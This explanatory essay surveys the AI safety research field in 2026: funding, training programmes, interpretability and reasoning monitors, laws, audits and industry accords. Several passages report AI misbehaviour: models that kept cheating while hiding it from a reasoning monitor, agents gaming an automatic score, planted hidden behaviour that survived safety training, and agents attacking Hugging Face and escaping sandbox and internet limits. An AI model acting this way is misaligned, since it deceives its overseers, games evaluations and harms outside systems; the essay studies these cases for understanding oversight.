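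The number of published papers on AI safety has grown faster. In 2026, 8.3% of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, were about AI safety (999 of 11,979). In 2019, the share at those two conferences and a third, NeurIPS, was 0.3%, or nine papers. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, using a fairly broad definition of AI safety that included work on tricking models with specially designed inputs. The counts exclude reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

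Most of this growth came from people outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a specialist organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, about 16%. The true share is higher because the list of organisations is incomplete, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion. Part of AI safety seems to be becoming mainstream machine learning research, while the original field is still growing. Many of the researchers outside the specialist organisations could probably continue if every specialist funder closed.

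If specialist funding ended, researchers might not continue with the same problems. Of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, 657 were on interpretability and only nine were on control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its operators. Interpretability interests people who just want to know how neural networks work, whereas control has less appeal to people who don't already take the danger seriously. Control would therefore probably suffer much more than interpretability from the loss of funding.

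### Fellowships, doctorates and permanent posts

Many people enter the field through short fellowships. MATS, a programme that began in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. It led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation, and Google DeepMind led 42. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, had also made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. It offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide.

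Longer training has less secure support. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships and is not accepting applications in autumn 2026. No reliable count exists of doctoral places or permanent academic posts in AI safety. Coefficient's grants include $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But for few of the new programmes has a university promised to employ people after the grant ends.

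Funders have a reason for this. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 may not finish until 2031, and a new professor may take longer to build a group. Coefficient thinks AI might transform the world within a few years, in which case the graduate and the group would come too late to help much. If the transformation takes twenty years, the field will need those posts, and funders will have missed several years when they could have paid for them. Coefficient says most of its work is worth doing in either case, but short fellowships and fast grants make more sense if the transformation comes soon.

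American degree programmes in cybernetics usually closed when their founders retired or died. AI safety courses are less likely to close that way because they have many teachers and belong to organisations with their own staff. But those organisations depend on grants, while a university usually keeps paying a tenured professor when a grant runs out. Interpretability has a better chance of lasting in universities than cybernetics had, because computer science departments already teach neural networks and can treat it as part of that subject.

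Companies recruit heavily from the field, but many of their researchers evidently also co-write or supervise work that others lead. Google DeepMind was the lead organisation on 42 of the safety papers but had at least one author on 107. OpenAI had at least one author on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Coefficient is trying to draw people out of companies by urging staff to start new organisations and encouraging its grantees to pay higher salaries. Funders also lose staff to companies' foundations. Michael Belinsky, who ran Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor.

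### Which results survive a new model

The tools for checking expert systems fell out of use partly because they suited only one kind of program. AI safety researchers face a milder version of this problem every few months, when a company releases a new model.

Interpretability researchers study the long lists of numbers that a language model produces as it processes text. One of their simplest tools, called a probe, works much like Rosenblatt's perceptron, with these numbers as its inputs. Researchers find its weights from examples, such as harmful and harmless texts. A more complex tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns in a dictionary that may contain millions. Researchers hope to recognise what each pattern stands for. In May 2024 Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When the researchers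 strengthened it, the model's replies constantly mentioned the bridge and even described the model as the bridge.

Researchers generally have to retrain both a probe's weights and the dictionary for a different model, because it uses its internal numbers differently. The procedure still carries over, and so does knowledge of how well it works. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it gave the autoencoders a lower priority. The result was disappointing, but later researchers could use it to choose a tool, which expert-system researchers could seldom do with the few trials they had. These methods also need only a neural network's internal numbers, so a new model threatens them much less than the disappearance of rules threatened the anomaly checkers.

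Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be less durable. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in the OpenAI experiment of March 2025 a second model checked those steps for cheating. The researchers also tried penalising the first model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model kept cheating, but its written reasoning showed this less clearly. That July, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several companies and research groups called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity, because changes in training might make the reasoning less informative.

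OpenAI researchers then developed tests of "monitorability", meaning how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In December 2025 they reported that the training methods of the time had not noticeably reduced it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. A 2025 finding about what a monitor could catch is therefore not good evidence about a 2026 model, although a decrease in one model doesn't mean that monitoring has stopped working.

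These results accumulate, though unevenly, by the looser version of Lakatos's test. Researchers have better procedures and measurements than they had in 2023, and OpenAI could detect the decrease only because it had measured earlier models. An assurance that a particular model is safe stays useful for about as long as people use that model. This gives the field steady work, but researchers who stopped for two years would have to repeat much of it.

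### AI systems as safety researchers

Companies have begun to use AI systems to do safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 project on how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. It reports that nine AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%.

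The gap is the difference between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reaches if it learns from correct labels. Suppose these are 60% and 80%. Closing 23% of the gap would give the strong model 64.6%, and closing 97% would give it 79.4%. The people spent seven days on the problem. The agents then worked for five days, or about 800 hours in total, and Anthropic put the cost at around $18,000.

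The result is impressive but narrow. The researchers had chosen a problem with an automatic score, so the agents could quickly find out whether an idea worked. Nobody has such a score for whether a model will behave well in situations its makers have not imagined. Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and people had to catch them. When the researchers tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Two people working for a week are also a weak standard for what human researchers can do.

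AI systems have also become good at reproducing published results, which affects whether a field's findings accumulate. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems given the code and data could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one test in 2024, and nearly all of them 15 months later. If checking earlier work becomes this easy, fewer mistaken findings should survive in a field that often publishes without formal review.

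How agents affect staffing depends on how much of the work is checking. Suppose a project takes a person 80 days of experiments and 20 days of checking the results. If agents do the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 28 days instead of 100. Even if the experiments took no time, it would still take 20. The Next Web reports that human code review has already become the constraint on programming at Anthropic.

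A safety group in this position would want fewer people who run experiments and more who can choose problems and judge results. But people usually learn to judge results by running experiments, the work that fellows at programmes like MATS do. If groups stop giving newcomers that work, they may later run short of people who can check the agents. Agents also need a lot of computing power, and groups outside the companies have to buy either that power or access to a company's model.

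### Working inside the companies

Access to advanced models is a good reason for a safety researcher to join an AI company. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports Anthropic's belief that leading on safety requires building such models. It also describes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who wanted to give a version of Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether ordinary training would remove the deception. In January 2024 Hubinger and his colleagues reported related experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour they had planted.

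Researchers outside the companies can do experiments like this on models with freely downloadable weights. They usually can't study a company's newest model before its release, see how the company trained it or change the training. Most outside groups also couldn't afford even 6% of Anthropic's research computing. A company can also build a successful method into its product within weeks.

One reason to doubt that AI safety research will last is that it depends on AI companies. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within a year, even though the team had eminent leaders and a public promise of computing power. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that safety research has unclear returns and competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later public version as playing down how much the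 company would sacrifice for safety. He also notes that the founders will keep control through a special class of shares, so new shareholders can't simply order them to cut safety research. Outsiders also couldn't easily stop the founders from cutting it.

Secrecy makes it hard to know how good the companies' safety work is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems doing AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before it became fully automatic. An Anthropic employee could have made the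 same criticisms, but the public might never have heard them.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If this works, people who want to check a company's claims will have less reason to become its employees. Such access would not help someone who wants to change how a model is trained, and the evaluators would still need funding from outside the company.

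## Laws, commitments and incidents that create demand for safety research

Most of the money for AI safety research comes from people who could stop giving it. Genetic toxicology had more secure support once American law required companies to test whether new chemicals cause mutations. By December 2026, the European Union and several American states had passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the companies that build them had made their own commitments.

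The main laws create duties to test a model, report on it or hire an outside auditor, but none requires a company to do safety research as such. Lawyers and engineers already on the staff can write most of the reports. Testing needs people who can design a test for a danger that may not have appeared yet, and an audit needs people whom the company doesn't employ.

### What the laws make developers do

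| Law | Timetable | Main duties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Test the riskiest models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | Not compulsory |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration and fees | None |
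| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 | Much the same as New York | Every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Compulsory registration of auditors from January 2029 | Rules for auditors, not developers | Optional |

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model is in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks they find and protect the model from attackers. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

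A company can do all this testing itself. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is optional, and Meta declined.

Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds that California and New York had already adopted, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under all three laws, the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that,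 of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. It must show the auditor unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

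The penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every half-hour. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the Illinois and New York laws both rule out lawsuits by private citizens, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Bad publicity from a critical audit may therefore worry a company more than the fine.

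A more serious weakness is that the auditor mostly measures the company against a document the company wrote. A developer that promises to run a particular test before every release can fail its audit by skipping the test, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" can hardly fail. People who checked expert systems had a similar difficulty, because most systems came with no written requirements. Illinois requires developers to cover ten topics, including dangers from models they use only internally, but lets them decide what to write about each.

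Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two newest laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bans unregistered people from doing audits needed for compliance with state law. SB 813 creates an optional government credential for "independent verification organizations". If somebody sues a company over harm from a model, the fact that it had an SB 813 audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

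That gives companies a reason to buy an audit, though perhaps a weak one until a court has shown how much an audit helps. One of the certifiers behind the Safe-KBS project doubted that software owners would want certificates. The Californian system would matter much more if an insurer gave AI companies a discount for being audited.

### Who would do the audits

The audit was the most disputed part of the Illinois bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and it passed the House 110 to 0. In California, the Business Software Alliance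 similarly complained that a state system would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

Compulsory annual audits could support a small profession. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Illinois law probably covers only a handful of developers. If ten developers each paid for the equivalent of ten full-time auditors, that would create 100 posts, about a sixth of the number in technical AI safety research in 2025. Those posts would at least continue if a philanthropist lost interest. California's register could cover far more auditors because it applies to AI systems of every kind, but many of those auditors would be checking matters such as privacy or discrimination.

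Safety researchers may not get most of this work. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors can meet its technical knowledge requirement through experience of employing or contracting with specialists. An accounting firm could win the contract and hire two or three researchers to help. California favours accountants even more, treating those who are licensed as already meeting some of its rules on independence and reporting. The EU's Digital Services Act has required independent audits of the largest online platforms for several years, and large accounting and consulting firms have done most of them.

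The rules on independence also differ. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign someone to a company's audit if that person was responsible for the same subject there in the previous 12 months. This could cause problems in a field where people often move between companies and research groups. The Illinois act forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, but it does not mention donors, so a nonprofit that depended on grants from Anthropic's founders could perhaps still audit Anthropic. California's broader test, which covers any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity, might prevent that.

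A legislature can repeal or delay any of these laws, and Congress could override all the state laws at once. Illinois lawmakers delayed their bill's starting date from 2027 to 2028 before passing it. In California, Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date for opening the register. A later governor could reverse the order without the legislature's approval.

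### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can withdraw their own promises more easily. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It instead promised public plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

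Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, and it may have been equally true when Anthropic made its original pledge. But it also applies to almost any expensive safety promise, because some competitor will nearly always refuse to match it. When a promise depends on a company's lead, strong competition weakens the promise and also gives the company more reason to cut corners.

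From 2028, Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises partly binding, but only while they remain in the framework. A developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic did roughly that when it changed its framework in February, so the Illinois law would probably have allowed the change.

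### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive all the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

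The accord also lets the companies choose their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a "giant loophole" in the deal, under a line about who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who can provide it, but the question is fair. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

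The accord is voluntary, but the companies that signed it now have deadlines to meet. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the administration's AI task force had adopted a charter. Its members met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. If they do, the accord will have created paid auditing work a year before the Illinois law does. But a company could then cancel the auditor's contract without penalty, unless the White House chose to retaliate.

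### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. In October Anthropic admitted six people from METR, an outside evaluator. They have desks, company computers and the promised access to internal systems, but may not see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

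Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators read the evidence and publish their conclusions. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over publication. Anthropic's final terms for the evaluator METR were more generous. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's reports but can't veto findings about risk, and METR can object publicly to a removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

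Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* includes comments from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs. Responding to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners on site. He said a group of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and he called the arrangement a pilot, which seems right. METR can still learn much more this way than from a published report.

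On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had pledged. It noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. The accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so a company that treats it as the standard can do less than it promised two weeks earlier. No law requires either company to keep its evaluators, and both can choose whom to invite.

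### How the incidents of 2026 changed safety work

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models had reached systems outside the test environment. These were the first widely known cases of advanced models from several companies reaching outside systems without anyone's permission.

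The clearest effect was on training schedules. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. These pauses were temporary, but they show that a formal promise isn't always necessary, since one of the companies had dropped its pledge to pause and the other was under heavy commercial pressure. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause with no fixed end. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

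Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities because the tests had gone wrong. An incident can therefore temporarily reduce safety testing while persuading people that they need more of it.

Changes in spending are harder to trace. Coefficient Giving made large grants in August, the month after the attack, but funders usually need more than a few weeks to investigate grants of that size, so the attack may not have prompted them. Nobody outside the companies can check whether their safety budgets rose. The known changes in staffing are modest and recent: METR's six people at Anthropic, OpenAI's assessors, and the internal teams that the accord's signatories agreed to form. These staffing changes may last longer than the pauses because they don't delay a product.

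The incidents cannot explain the Illinois law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that both chambers had passed it by the end of May and the governor signed it in early July, days before the attack. The incidents probably did influence the accord and Newsom's order, which came afterwards. The accord calls for companies to make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Newsom's order called for advice on reporting cases in which developers lose control of a model. It also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside the companies and requiring a "kill switch" checked by the government.

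Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator and soon did, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the timing of the attack supports the argument, and a law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover this kind of danger. The Illinois act also covers extensive internal use.

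The Tuskegee scandal led Congress to pass a law, but by December the incidents of 2026 had led only to a voluntary agreement at the federal level. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation.

### Safety, ethics or security

People who want limits on AI disagree about how to describe the problem. AI safety researchers mostly worry about severe harm, while AI ethics researchers mostly worry about unfair treatment by existing systems. Officials have traditionally used "security" to mean protection against attacks by criminals or foreign states, but since the summer of 2026 the word has also covered attacks by the models themselves.

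These descriptions have produced different laws. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biased hiring program could harm many thousands of people without meeting that definition, so a researcher who studies discrimination would find little work in an Illinois audit. Colorado's AI law of 2024, by contrast, covered decisions about employment, housing, credit and similar matters, and applied to businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it.

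National governments have responded most readily to security concerns. The accord concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Treating safety as a security matter also brings secrecy. Illinois allows developers to redact audit reports to protect national security, and it exempts the unredacted reports and the auditors' working papers from public records requests. A security framing can therefore bring in money but make it harder for researchers to build on earlier results, because they are not allowed to read some of them.

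The best-known dispute between the safety and ethics groups followed a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored people AI companies were already exploiting. They worried partly that the more dramatic risks would draw attention away from present harms.

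In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle what happens to grants and posts, where money for one subject can come directly at the expense of another. Safety and ethics researchers also seldom work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied more than 6,000 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other.

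The two groups have sometimes wanted the same rules anyway. The sponsor of AB 1405 said, in almost these words, that companies should not "grade their own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), an argument either group could have made. The opposition on record to the Illinois and California audits came from software and technology trade associations.

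### Would compulsory audits lead to research?

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in the 1990s that auditors often inspect an organisation's system of controls because it is easier to check than the work itself. The organisation then learns to produce records that satisfy auditors. The new AI laws are open to this objection. California defines a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, and an Illinois auditor must assess internal controls in detail. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) already advises companies to build "audit-ready governance structures" and keep consistent records. It also warns that an audit report could become evidence against them, which gives them a reason to write less down.

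Routine checking can produce important findings without new ideas, as when an auditor discovers that a company skipped a promised test. Routine testing and research can also support each other, as in genetic toxicology, where large international studies examined the standard mutation tests.

AI auditors will have far less data. Suppose Illinois produces ten audit reports a year, one per company, five favourable and five critical, and the companies have an average 20% chance of a serious incident in any year. That gives about two incidents a year. Even if the favourably audited companies were half as likely to have an incident, it would take many years to tell that difference from chance. Records of less serious failures would help, because there are more of them. The Illinois agency will publish only anonymous and combined information about incidents, so outsiders won't be able to match an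 incident to an audit.

The European law gives research a more direct role, because it requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. If a researcher shows that models can recognise a common test and behave better during it, a developer may have trouble justifying still using that test. Someone then has to invent a replacement. But companies and regulators can argue for years about what the state of the art is, and a cautious regulator may accept an older, familiar method.

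Illinois requires developers only to describe how they take account of standards and best practices. An auditor there can confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without asking whether the tests detect anything. For now, a researcher who wants to find out whether they do would have to apply to a foundation for funding or work for the company.
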